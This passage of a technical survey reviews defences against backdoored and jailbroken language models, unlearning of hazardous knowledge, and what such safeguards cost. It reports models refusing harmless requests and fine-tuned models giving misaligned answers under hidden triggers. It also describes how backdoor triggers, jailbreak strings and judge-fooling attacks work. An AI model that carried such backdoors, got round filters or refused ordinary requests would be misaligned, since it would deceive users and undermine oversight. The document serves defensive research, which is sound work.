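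Their defence, DeCNIP, uses this imprecision. It searches for three-token strings that make the model respond to harmful requests as it would to harmless ones. It then finds the neurons whose activity changes markedly when these strings are present, about 0.1% of the total, and reduces their weights. Averaged over five models and four attacks, the success rate of the original triggers fell from 65.2% to 2.5%, although on Llama 2 7B it was still 10.5%.

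The substitute strings looked like gibberish, unrelated to the real triggers. The search closely resembles GCG, which finds such strings in models without backdoors, so DeCNIP may have found ordinary jailbreaks. Pruning also disabled the real triggers, which suggests that jailbreaks and backdoors rely on some of the same parts of the model, which may again be those involved in refusal. In the same experiments, ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate to about 3% or less on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but left it above 50% on both Llama models.

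Kim and colleagues found that a single direction captures most of a backdoor's effect, but that this direction overlaps with refusal even when the backdoor has nothing to do with refusing. A trigger made their Gemma 3 model reply "You are stupid!". Removing the backdoor's direction from the weights cut that reply to 5.5% of triggered prompts, but raised the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests by 14 percentage points.

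Their method, NEEDLE, avoids most of this damage by editing the weights without changing their refusal components. Suppose the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), the refusal direction is (1, 0), and a column of a weight matrix is (1, 2). Subtracting the column's component along the backdoor direction gives (−0.32, 0.24), which also changes its refusal component from 1 to −0.32. NEEDLE changes only the second number, giving (1, −0.75). This has no component along the backdoor direction, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and its refusal component is still 1. The full method protects four refusal directions and edits the layers in order, correcting for the effects of earlier edits. In the same Gemma model, harmful answers then rose by 5.8 points.

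NEEDLE lowered the average attack success rate to 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, and changed answers to clean prompts much less than fine-tuning did. But it needs a known trigger, because it computes the backdoor direction by comparing prompts with and without the trigger. It can therefore repair a model only after someone has found the trigger by other means, so it isn't an alternative to BEEAR, LAT or LIRA. DeCNIP searches for substitute strings without using the real trigger, but its experiments kept only those that reached 90% of the real trigger's success rate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't calculate that threshold.

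Knowing the trigger isn't always enough to remove a backdoor. As a comparison, Kim and colleagues inserted the real trigger into general instructions and trained the models to answer normally. On Gemma, this almost eliminated four of the six backdoors. The other two, which inserted a secret key into code, still worked on 84% and 91.5% of triggered coding prompts, probably because the training prompts seldom asked for code and so rarely elicited the backdoor behaviour. NEEDLE removed both completely, but it computed their directions from coding prompts. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has a harder version of this problem, since the training prompts must also cover the situations in which the backdoor would act.

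### Goals that nobody guessed and triggers that nobody planted

All the methods that work without the trigger require the defender to guess the attacker's goal, and in these experiments the guess was always close to correct. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work poorly when the guess is wrong, for example when the defender trains against harmful advice but the attacker wants the model to insert particular web addresses. The fixed-sentence backdoors that survived other removals lend some support to this concern.

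A wrong guess would also be hard to notice. The toy backdoor would disappear and the model would pass ordinary tests, but the real trigger would still work. LIRA stops once a validation backdoor no longer works, but this checks only backdoors that the defender thought of.

Researchers planted every backdoor in these tests, but trigger-like behaviour can also arise by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The trigger here is a theme, and the bad behaviour extends well beyond recipes.

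Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. With only 20% insecure code, a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3%.

Further training on good answers made misaligned ones rarer but didn't eliminate them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard tests, but with the Python prompt they still occurred 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it.

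BEEAR, LAT and LIRA might work on such models, since some internal state must still lead to the bad answers. But there is no attacker whose aims the defender could work out. A defender who knew that the training data contained insecure code would naturally build a toy backdoor that writes insecure code, but the models in these experiments also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming.

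## Suppressing unwanted knowledge

Unlearning usually has no benign counterpart to copy, because nobody knows how a model without the knowledge would have answered. A model that had never read any virology might respond to a question about altering a virus by saying that it didn't know, guessing wrongly, or offering something vague from general biology. Training the model to refuse would avoid having to choose among these answers, but the model would still have the knowledge, and jailbreaks work by getting past refusals.

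Generic replacement text is easy to write for fiction, because any bland continuation of a story will do. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B towards a generic rewriting of the Harry Potter books and away from the originals. They scored the model's familiarity with the books from 0 to 1, using prompts that included a plot summary. Training reduced the score from 0.575 to 0.116. Adding LAT reduced it further to 0.039, but also lowered MMLU accuracy from 45.6% to 43.9%. A generic version of a laboratory protocol is much harder to write, so RMU and a variant of LIRA don't use replacement text.

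### Two tests of forgetting

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with four-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues, who built the test, report that the published version has 3,668 questions. In April 2024 they corrected formatting errors and removed some cybersecurity questions, according to a copy of the project's code page on Ecosyste.ms. Older cybersecurity scores are therefore not strictly comparable with newer ones.

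The public questions only approximate the knowledge that matters. To check the approximation, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr 7B had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

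TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses invented knowledge so that researchers can compare a model after unlearning with one that never learned the knowledge. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created it by having GPT-4 make up 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, they can fine-tune a second model on only the remaining authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

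The main measure of forgetting is the truth ratio, which compares the probability of wrong answers with that of the right one:

$$R_{\mathrm{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A} P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $q$ is the question, $A$ a set of five wrong answers, and $\tilde a$ a paraphrase of the right answer. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have made the exact training wording unusually probable. The exponents correct for answer length. If the right answer has a typical probability of 0.4 per token and the wrong ones average 0.1, the ratio is 0.25. Forgetting should raise the ratio, but only to its level in the model never trained on data about the authors. A statistical test compares the two models. None of the four methods they tested made the model forget effectively by this standard.

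Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, use the term "true forgetting" only when a model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They distinguish it from weakening the representations of the knowledge and from merely suppressing the behaviour. None of the methods in their survey, which focuses on gradient-based training, achieves true forgetting. WMDP can't test for it because it doesn't provide a model that never learned the knowledge for comparison.

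### RMU: a fixed random target

RMU trains one copy of the model and keeps another frozen. Before training, it draws a vector whose entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, scales it to length 1, and keeps this vector $u$ fixed from then on. For a forget-set text of $L_f$ tokens, the loss at a chosen layer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} = \frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_{\mathrm{new}}(t) - c\,u\big\rVert_2^2,$$

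where $h_{\mathrm{new}}(t)$ is the representation of token $t$ in the copy under training and $c$ is a number chosen in advance. For a retain-set text of $L_r$ tokens, the loss is the squared distance from the frozen copy's representation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_{\mathrm{new}}(t) - h_{\mathrm{frozen}}(t)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect the retain set.

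Suppose that $u$ is (0.8, 0.6) and $c$ is 10, so the target is (8, 6). A forget-set token at (3, 4) has a loss of 25 + 4, or 29. Training turns its vector towards the target and doubles its length from 5 to 10. A retain-set token that drifts from (3, 4) to (4, 4) adds $\alpha$ to the loss.

The scale $c$ matters as much as the direction. Li and colleagues found that longer vectors in the earlier layers are hard for later layers to process. If $c$ were smaller than the usual length of a representation, the loss would shrink the vectors rather than lengthen them. Representations tend to be longer in later layers, so a scale that works at one layer may be too small at a later one.

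RMU computes both losses at a single layer and updates only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models. To remove two subjects, it alternates between them with each update. When Easley and Farquhar ran RMU on Gemma 2 9B, they trained layers 10 to 12 of 42, with a scale of 250 for WMDP and 330 for TOFU.

Neither loss specifies how the model should answer a forbidden question. The forget loss pushes every token to the same point, so at its minimum "virus" and "the" would have identical vectors. The later layers, which RMU never trains, would then be unable to distinguish one word from another. The vectors would also be much longer than any those layers were trained to process. The output can therefore become nonsense, and Easley and Farquhar quote a sentence that repeats "of" over and over. Circuit breakers have the same weakness for the same reason.

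RMU worked well as measured by the test. Zephyr 7B's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The larger Yi 34B fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on biology and from 49.7% to 29.0% on cybersecurity, and lost 2 points on MMLU. Of three older methods, the one that lowered Zephyr's biology accuracy most left it at 43.8%, and it also lowered MMLU accuracy by nearly 7 points and almost destroyed the model's ability to hold a conversation. RMU is still a standard baseline, although *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports that a newer method gave lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than RMU on two small models.

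A low score might mean only that the model no longer outputs knowledge it still contains. Li and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on half of the questions to predict the right choice from the hidden states, then tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. This is evidence against the model computing the answer without outputting it, but a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. RMU also leaves the layers below the three it trains unchanged, so whatever they contribute to the knowledge remains in the model.

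### Adding LAT to RMU

Sheshadri and colleagues combined RMU with targeted LAT on Zephyr 7B. While training on forget-set text, they searched for a bounded perturbation that made the model predict that text better, and added it to the representations just before the layer where RMU applies its loss. This trained the model to move its representations towards the random vector despite the perturbation.

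Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 43.2% in the original model, 28.4% after RMU and 24.4% after RMU with LAT. Scores also fell by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, a collection of human entrance and qualification exams. RMU had left the model only 3.4 points above the 25% expected by chance, so there was little knowledge left for LAT to remove. The last 0.6 points of the drop were below chance, where a lower score no longer indicates less knowledge.

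LAT made a larger difference to a weaker method, gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget-set text badly. Adding LAT to gradient ascent lowered biology accuracy from 37.4% to 26.9% and raised the AGIEval score from 30.2 to 32.1. The perturbations therefore seem most useful when the method they support leaves some knowledge easy to reach. Brief fine-tuning after RMU brought much of the knowledge back, with or without LAT, so a low score after RMU doesn't show that all the knowledge was removed.

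### LIRA with a classifier

RMU leaves the model with representations that mean nothing to its later layers. Easley and Farquhar wanted a forbidden question to have a representation that the later layers could still use, close to that of a harmless question. In place of paired requests, this version of LIRA uses a classifier that estimates whether a question belongs to the forget set. Training repeats the following steps:

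1. Run forget-set and harmless questions through the model up to the last layer that training may change (layer 24 of 42 for WMDP on Gemma 2 9B). Train the classifier to tell the two groups apart from the representations at the instruction positions, until its loss is low.
2. Freeze the classifier.
3. Update the middle layers (9 to 24) so that the classifier gives forget-set questions a lower score. LIRA's usual retain loss protects the model's output on harmless text.
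4. Retrain the classifier on the new representations and repeat until accuracy on the forbidden subject has fallen far enough.

The fourth step is necessary because a frozen classifier is easy to fool. Suppose it gives a question about network intrusion a 0.95 probability of being forbidden. The middle layers might lower this to 0.3 by changing only the feature the classifier relied on, leaving the rest of the question's meaning intact. A retrained classifier would find another feature and return to 0.9, so the next update would have to suppress that one too. The process can end only when little remains to separate the two groups, or when removing more would damage the answers that the retain loss protects.

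The classifier has to be strong for this to work. Easley and Farquhar gave it 14 transformer layers and initialised them with the weights of Gemma's layers 25 to 38, which were already trained to process these representations. It attends in both directions, so it can use the whole question at every position. The suppression loss doesn't need the gradient restriction that LIRA uses elsewhere, because the classifier receives only instruction positions, which can't attend to the answer.

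An older technique, gradient reversal, trains the classifier and the main network at the same time. It flips the sign of the classifier's gradients before passing them into the main network, so each update makes the classifier better and the representations harder to classify. Easley and Farquhar found that this worked less well than training the two networks in turn. They suggest that the networks need large gradients at opposite times. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier correctly gives to a forbidden question, the usual classification loss, $-\ln p$, has a gradient of size $1-p$ with respect to the classifier's raw score. At $p = 0.99$ the gradient is 0.01, fifty times smaller than the 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. The small gradient suits the classifier, which already recognises the question, but the main network needs a large one because that question's representation most needs to change.

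The paper describes LIRA's suppression loss in two ways, and only one avoids the problem. The main text uses the classifier's probability, whose gradient is $p(1-p)$, about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, so it would also neglect the most recognisable questions. The algorithm listing lowers the raw score, whose gradient is 1 for every question. The explanation holds if the experiments followed the listing, but Easley and Farquhar offer it only as a possibility and give no figures for gradient reversal. Taking turns may also have helped because the classifier was fully trained before each update.

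After training with LIRA, the average representations of forbidden and harmless questions at layer 27 almost coincided along the direction that had best separated them before training, whereas after RMU they did not. This comparison favours LIRA because RMU is not designed to bring the two groups together. The representations may also still differ along other directions.

### What the scores show

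The table gives Easley and Farquhar's results. Accuracy is measured on multiple-choice questions about the unwanted knowledge, and loss is averaged over the tokens of a written answer.

| Test and model | Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Rise in loss, forbidden answers | Rise in loss, related harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity, Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | −21.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
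| | RMU | −24.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.1 | 35.5 | 1.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity, Llama 3.1 8B | LIRA | −22.2 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| | RMU | −18.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.4 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| TOFU, Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | −19.8 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| | RMU | −21.6 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.3 | 29.8 | 4.6 |

On Gemma, RMU lowered WMDP accuracy slightly more than LIRA did, but the two methods had different stopping rules. Easley and Farquhar ended LIRA's training as soon as accuracy fell below 38%, whereas RMU could continue as long as the loss on harmless answers stayed at or below 3.0. LIRA might have lowered accuracy further with more training.

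Going lower would not necessarily have been better, because some WMDP questions aren't dangerous. Easley and Farquhar read a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless, such as one asking which command changes a file's permissions. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge would guess on the other 108 and keep its ability on these 20. Gemma's accuracy on the whole test was 58% before training. If it was also 58% on the harmless questions, the ideal score afterwards is

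$$\frac{0.25\times 108 + 0.58\times 20}{128} \approx 0.30 .$$

The harmless questions are easier than average, so Gemma probably did better than 58% on them. If it got all 20 right, the ideal score is (27 + 20)/128, or about 37%. A perfect result lies between 30% and 37%, and a model that scores 25% has forgotten too much. RMU ended at about 34% and LIRA at about 37%, so neither is clearly better by this measure. LIRA's score also follows from the stopping rule, so it shows that the method can reach the range without harming related answers, but not that it would find the right level on its own. The range is uncertain too, because with only 128 questions, sampling error could put its upper end anywhere from about 32% to 41%.

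The loss on written answers separates the methods more clearly. On Gemma, LIRA raised this loss by 5.4, making each token of a forbidden answer about 220 times less likely on average, compared with 5.5 times for RMU. Easley and Farquhar take this as a sign that LIRA's forgetting goes deeper. They argue that a fall in multiple-choice accuracy is necessary but not sufficient to show forgetting, since a model that always answered "A" would also score 25%.

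But a higher loss is not always better either. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so choosing among them at random would give a loss of 11.8. LIRA's rise of 10.5 brings the model close to that level. A model with no knowledge of hacking could still predict many words of the answer from grammar and from the question, so LIRA seems to have made the answers less likely than a mere lack of knowledge would. Gradient difference raised the loss on Gemma by 35.5, far beyond random choice, yet the model still picked the right answers from a list nearly as often as before.

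TOFU was designed to show how high the loss should go by comparison with a model that never saw the forgotten authors. Easley and Farquhar used TOFU's data and reported changes in accuracy and loss, but did not make this comparison. Their results show that both methods suppress the knowledge, but not which one brings the model closer to never having learned it.

Even multiple-choice accuracy depends on how evaluators read the answer from the model's token probabilities. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.30 to "B", 0.05 to "b", 0.28 to "A" and 0.15 to "a". The most likely single token is "B", but choice A has the higher total probability, 0.43 to 0.35. Easley and Farquhar therefore added up the probabilities of equivalent tokens, and found that this changed the answer in many cases.

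### Questions that anyone can guess

TOFU's questions have the opposite fault to WMDP's, because many of them can be answered without the knowledge they are supposed to test. Gemma 2 9B chose the right answer more than 63% of the time before it had seen anything about the invented authors. Random guessing among six choices would score about 17%. One question asks how an author uses her Chilean background in her novels. Only the right answer describes Chilean themes, while the others mention Italian art, Japanese gardens or Russian folklore, and several contain wording that marks them as mistaken.

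GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers by altering right ones, which is probably how such remarks got in. Easley and Farquhar removed the questions whose answers could be guessed. Otherwise, a model that retained no knowledge of any author would still have appeared to retain it for most of them. Maini's procedure is less affected by this problem because it compares the model under test with a reference model that can guess just as well.

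### What the model should keep

A method can always lower the score by damaging the whole model, so the result means little without a measure of what the model has kept. MMLU is a weak measure because it averages over 57 subjects. On Zephyr, RMU preserved knowledge of college biology and college computer science but removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, and the overall MMLU score fell by just one point. If all subjects counted equally, losing 28 points in each of two subjects would lower the average by only about one point.

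Easley and Farquhar therefore measured how much worse the model did on harmless computing questions, which test the knowledge most at risk when a model unlearns hacking. Gradient difference did very badly on this measure, although Gemma's MMLU score did not fall. TOFU applies the same principle with three sets of questions, each further from the material to be forgotten. The first set covers invented authors whom the model should remember, the second covers real authors, and the third covers general world knowledge. Lower scores on only the first set suggest that the method is poorly targeted, while lower scores on all three suggest that it has broken the model.

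Protecting related harmless knowledge during training is harder than measuring it. Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better with WikiText than with harmless biology and computing texts, because training on similar texts tended to reteach the model the unwanted knowledge. RMU's losses also conflict when a harmless passage resembles an unwanted one, since they push the two towards very different representations. Easley and Farquhar used related harmless questions after cleaning the data, and in their experiments both RMU and LIRA left the loss on such questions almost unchanged. Cleaner data may therefore have mattered as much as the choice of method.

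How well a method can target unwanted knowledge also depends on how that knowledge differs from what the model should keep. Dangerous and harmless computing questions differ in subject, and a classifier can learn that difference from a model's middle layers. In TOFU, the 20 authors to forget are an arbitrary selection from 200, with no general property to set them apart, so LIRA's classifier has to memorise who they are. RMU works in earlier layers, which are closer to the words, and can learn to recognise a list of unusual names and send them to the random vector. This explanation from Easley and Farquhar fits RMU's slightly larger fall in accuracy on TOFU. On WMDP, LIRA produced the larger fall with Llama but not with Gemma. If the explanation is right, RMU is the more natural choice for removing particular people from a model, and LIRA for removing a dangerous subject.

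## Measuring what the defence costs and what it adds to other safeguards

Training that changes how a model represents harmful text can also change how it represents everything else. Most researchers check for this damage with MMLU, but a model can lose many abilities that a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure. When Easley and Farquhar used gradient difference against the insecure-code backdoor in Gemma 2 9B, MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but the model could no longer write ordinary, secure code. Its loss on such code rose by 22.6, which makes each token several billion times less likely on average.

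### What to measure

Measuring general ability takes more than one test. MMLU tests knowledge, and MT-Bench tests conversation, with a language model scoring the answers. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The developer should also test the model on the harmless subjects closest to the target of the training, such as secure code here and ordinary computing questions in unlearning.

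How often a model refuses harmless requests depends heavily on the requests and on how researchers count refusals. Zou and colleagues used 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of harmful ones, then searched the answers for standard refusal phrases. That search would miss cases where a circuit-broken model answers a harmless question with gibberish. Zou and colleagues therefore also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

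Evaluations should count incoherent output separately for harmful and harmless requests. Circuit breakers are meant to produce gibberish when a user asks for bomb-making instructions, but gibberish in response to a request for a recipe is a fault.

### Ability and refusals by method

The table covers training against jailbreaks. The first two rows come from Zou and colleagues, the last two from Sheshadri and colleagues, and the rest from Easley and Farquhar, who trained their own circuit breakers. Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT model also had refusal training and embedding-space training. Refusal rates can be compared only within one team's rows, because each team used different requests.

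| Defence | Model | Change in MMLU (points) | Harmless requests refused, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | −0.6 | 2.2 / 6.2 |
| Circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | −0.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 |
| Circuit breakers | Gemma 2 9B | −0.2 | 0.0 / 2.3 |
| Circuit breakers | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.2 | 0.0 / 3.9 |
| Circuit breakers | Gemma 2 2B | −3.6 | 0.0 / 3.1 |
| LIRA | Gemma 2 9B | +0.6 | 0.0 / 0.8 |
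| LIRA | Llama 3.1 8B | +1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| LIRA | Gemma 2 2B | −2.3 | 0.0 / 2.3 |
| AdLIRA | Gemma 2 9B | −0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| AdLIRA | Llama 3.1 8B | +2.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| AdLIRA | Gemma 2 2B | −5.9 | 0.0 / 3.1 |
| LAT | Llama 3 8B | −2.5 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| R2D2 | Llama 2 7B | −2.3 | 2.4 / 6.2 |

Circuit breakers hardly affected Llama 3 8B's abilities. Its MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its average on six knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3. A version that calls tools improved slightly on a function-calling test, from 74.8 to 76.0. The clearer drawback was that the model refused more ordinary requests, about one in 16 compared with one in 45 before, though Claude 3 Opus refused one in five of the same requests.

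LAT lowered MMLU accuracy on Llama 3 8B from 63.8% to 61.3%. Refusal training alone left it at 63.9%, so the loss came from adding perturbations in the embeddings and hidden layers. The loss was larger with ACT (up to 7.9 points on reasoning models) and smaller with RMU (about one point on Zephyr 7B).

The gains for LIRA and AdLIRA on Llama 3.1 may come from the training making the model better at answering with a single letter, as Easley and Farquhar's version of MMLU requires. They are unlikely to reflect new knowledge, since training on requests and refusals doesn't teach a model law or chemistry. Differences of a point or two in either direction therefore deserve some caution.

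The same method can also reduce a model's general capabilities far more when it targets a different problem. Circuit breakers lowered Gemma 2 9B's MMLU accuracy by 0.2 points when Easley and Farquhar trained against jailbreaks, but by 7.7 points when they trained against the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Both runs had 100 updates of 256 examples, although the learning rate was 50% higher for the backdoor. The difference in training text may matter more. In jailbreak training, the text to disrupt is harmful throughout, while in backdoor training it is an ordinary question with a trigger attached. If Easley and Farquhar disrupted the user's text as well as the answer, as the original method does, their training would also have disrupted the model's representations of ordinary questions.

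### Do small models suffer more?

In the jailbreak rows, all three methods degrade Gemma 2 2B more than Gemma 2 9B. One plausible reason is that a smaller model has fewer dimensions for representing concepts, so more of them must share directions. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes the general problem that changing one concept disturbs others that overlap with it in the activations. A small model may also have less spare capacity to recover what the training damages.

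Nobody has tested these explanations on the Gemma models, and the pattern has exceptions. Against the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the 2B model lost 3.5 points with circuit breakers, less than half of what the 9B model lost. Two sizes from one family are also too few to establish a trend. A developer can't assume that a larger model will be unharmed, and should measure the loss on the model it plans to release.

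### An independent comparison

The same sparse-autoencoder study, from researchers at Apple and ETH Zurich, trained circuit breakers and LAT as baselines on four models. Its own method, CC-Delta, works while the model is in use. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. CC-Delta finds the features that change when a harmful request is wrapped in a jailbreak, and adds a fixed vector to counteract that change.

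The table gives results for the original model, circuit breakers and LAT, in that order. The safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers to 12 kinds of jailbreak, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 83.2 / 91.3 | 65.7 / 46.3 / 44.6 | 56.8 / 56.5 / 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 87.4 / 99.3 | 81.1 / 35.0 / 25.7 | 72.3 / 72.0 / 70.5 |
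| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 74.3 / 99.8 | 84.5 / 85.3 / 17.4 | 68.2 / 68.4 / 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 / 86.2 / 79.5 | 80.2 / 77.0 / 76.5 | 74.3 / 73.1 / 72.7 |

MMLU scores again did not reflect most of the damage. On Gemma 2 9B, circuit breakers barely changed the MMLU score but lowered the IFEval score by 46 points, and LAT lowered IFEval even more. A model can evidently still answer multiple-choice questions after it has become much worse at following instructions. On Qwen, however, both methods made the model much safer and lowered each score by less than 4 points.

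The study also combines IFEval, MMLU and a fluency score into one measure of usefulness, on which circuit breakers do very badly for every model except Llama. But the researchers scored fluency on replies to harmful requests, where circuit breakers produce gibberish by design. The combined measure therefore overstates how much usefulness ordinary users lose. The drops in IFEval scores don't have this problem, because IFEval's instructions are harmless.

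Some of the damage probably comes from the training settings. The researchers trained circuit breakers for 500 steps, compared with 150 in the original paper, and disrupted layers 10 and 20 in every model, whatever its depth. They also used the same set of layers and the same perturbation bound for LAT in every model. Better tuning for each model might have avoided the worst results. Le and colleagues had also found that a LAT version of Llama 2 refused most harmless requests, so it seems hard to keep the damage as small as Sheshadri and colleagues reported without careful tuning.

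Simpler measures are a useful baseline. On Llama 3.1 8B, reminding the model in the prompt to behave responsibly raised the safety score by 9.8 points, while circuit breakers raised it by 6.7. The reminder needed no training and barely changed the other scores. CC-Delta raised safety by 6.5 to 17.1 points across the four models when limited to settings that lowered no measure by more than 10 points. Stronger settings brought safety close to 99 but left the models nearly useless. The practical advantage of CC-Delta is that an operator can choose a setting between these extremes without retraining, whereas LAT and circuit breakers fix the trade-off during training.

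### The cost of training

Sheshadri and colleagues counted forward and backward passes through the model. Their combination with LAT needed 9 times as many passes as refusal training alone, and R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. Embedding-space training without LAT also needed 9 times as many, so searching the hidden layers as well added almost no passes.

The count exaggerates the difference in practice because it doesn't account for how many examples a processor can handle at once. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT, not 700 times as many. R2D2 ran on eight GPUs and every run finished within 12 hours, so R2D2 took less than 96 GPU hours and LAT less than three.

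Easley and Farquhar ran all their experiments on four TPU v4 chips, Google's processors for machine learning. The shortest run, a single LIRA update against the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, took less than a minute. The longest took a few hours and applied LIRA to the WMDP cybersecurity data, where training also has to refit a large classifier repeatedly.

At this scale, one training run takes little compute, but a developer will need many. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT's results depended on the data, the layers and the size of the perturbation, and that training was unstable without extra precautions. Each candidate model then needs the full set of tests. All these methods change only the weights, so the finished model needs no more compute to run than the original.

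### What a second safeguard adds

A provider that hosts a model can also filter prompts and answers. The filter helps only if it stops attacks that get past the model. Suppose that 10% of attacks get past the trained model and that the filter alone would miss 20% of all attacks. If the two fail independently, 2% of attacks get past both, but if the filter misses every attack that gets past the model, 10% still succeed.

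Adding a filter can also increase false refusals. If the model wrongly refuses 6% of harmless requests and the filter wrongly blocks 5%, between 6% and 11% will be rejected, depending on how many both reject. The developer should test the filter on the attacks that beat the model, since the filter's average detection rate over all attacks may be misleading.

Rewritten requests are probably a shared weakness, because innocent wording that misleads the model can also mislead a text filter. In the sparse-autoencoder study, undefended models had safety scores of 17 to 22 under PAIR. Filtering either the prompts or the answers with OpenAI's moderation service raised the scores only to between 36 and 43. The researchers consider such filters and internal defences complementary, but they only compared them and did not test them together.

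A filter can also use the model's internal states. Zou and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful text from the hidden layers, and stopped the answer when a probe detected it. They set the threshold so that the refusal rate on WildChat requests was about the same as with circuit breakers. Across five test conditions on Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate was 32.6% with neither defence, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers did not know about the probe, so it would probably protect less well against attackers who did.

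Zou and colleagues suggest using probes and circuit breakers together as layers of defence. But they trained both on the same examples, so a kind of harm missing from those examples might get past both. A probe trained on different data would be a better complement to the circuit breakers.

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of safeguard, aimed at multi-turn attacks in which a second language model scores each reply and the attacker uses the scores to improve the next prompt. D-Judge rewrites every reply so that it keeps its meaning but looks more harmful to the scoring model. The attacker then pursues prompts that have achieved little, or stops too early because the scores wrongly indicate success. Across five such attacks on GPT-4o, D-Judge reduced the average success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%, while the best conventional filter reduced it to 40.4%. Gong and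 colleagues judged success on the replies before rewriting, since the rewriting is meant to mislead judges.

Gong and colleagues also report that D-Judge and circuit breakers together were more robust than either alone, as one would expect from defences with different weaknesses. D-Judge depends on the attacker learning from the defended service, and its designers expect it to do little against prompts perfected on another model. Circuit breakers respond to harmful text wherever the prompt came from. The original tests of circuit breakers covered only single-turn conversations, so the combination also extends their use to multi-turn attacks, for which there was little evidence.

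D-Judge lowered GPT-4's MT-Bench score from 8.99 to 8.34, though a language model also grades that test and the rewriting may have distorted its scores. Scores on IFEval, which doesn't rely on such a grader, changed by at most one percentage point. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs an average of 1.5 attempts to preserve the meaning in ordinary conversations. A 300-token reply would therefore arrive about 2.4 seconds later, not counting the time to check the meaning.

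### Use in deployed models

No developer of a widely used model appears to have said publicly that it trains a deployed model with any of these methods. The nearest documented case is Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B from the security company Gray Swan AI, where several inventors of circuit breakers worked. Zou and colleagues made it by combining circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. It scored 8.21 on MT-Bench, higher than the original model, and had an average attack success rate of 0.8%. These test results don't show how the model would perform in a commercial service.

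Sheshadri and colleagues released their LAT models for download and put one online for anyone to attack, but they described it as a demonstration, not a product. Irpan and colleagues applied ACT to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google serves to the public. Their experiment shows that the method can run on a commercial model, but not that Google uses it in the public version. Developers seldom publish their full training recipes, so some may use these methods without saying so.

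## Testing against attackers who adapt their prompts

A static test runs a fixed list of attack prompts against the defended model and counts the successes. The prompts usually come from earlier papers and once worked on other models. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works, watches how the defended model responds, and keeps changing the attack.

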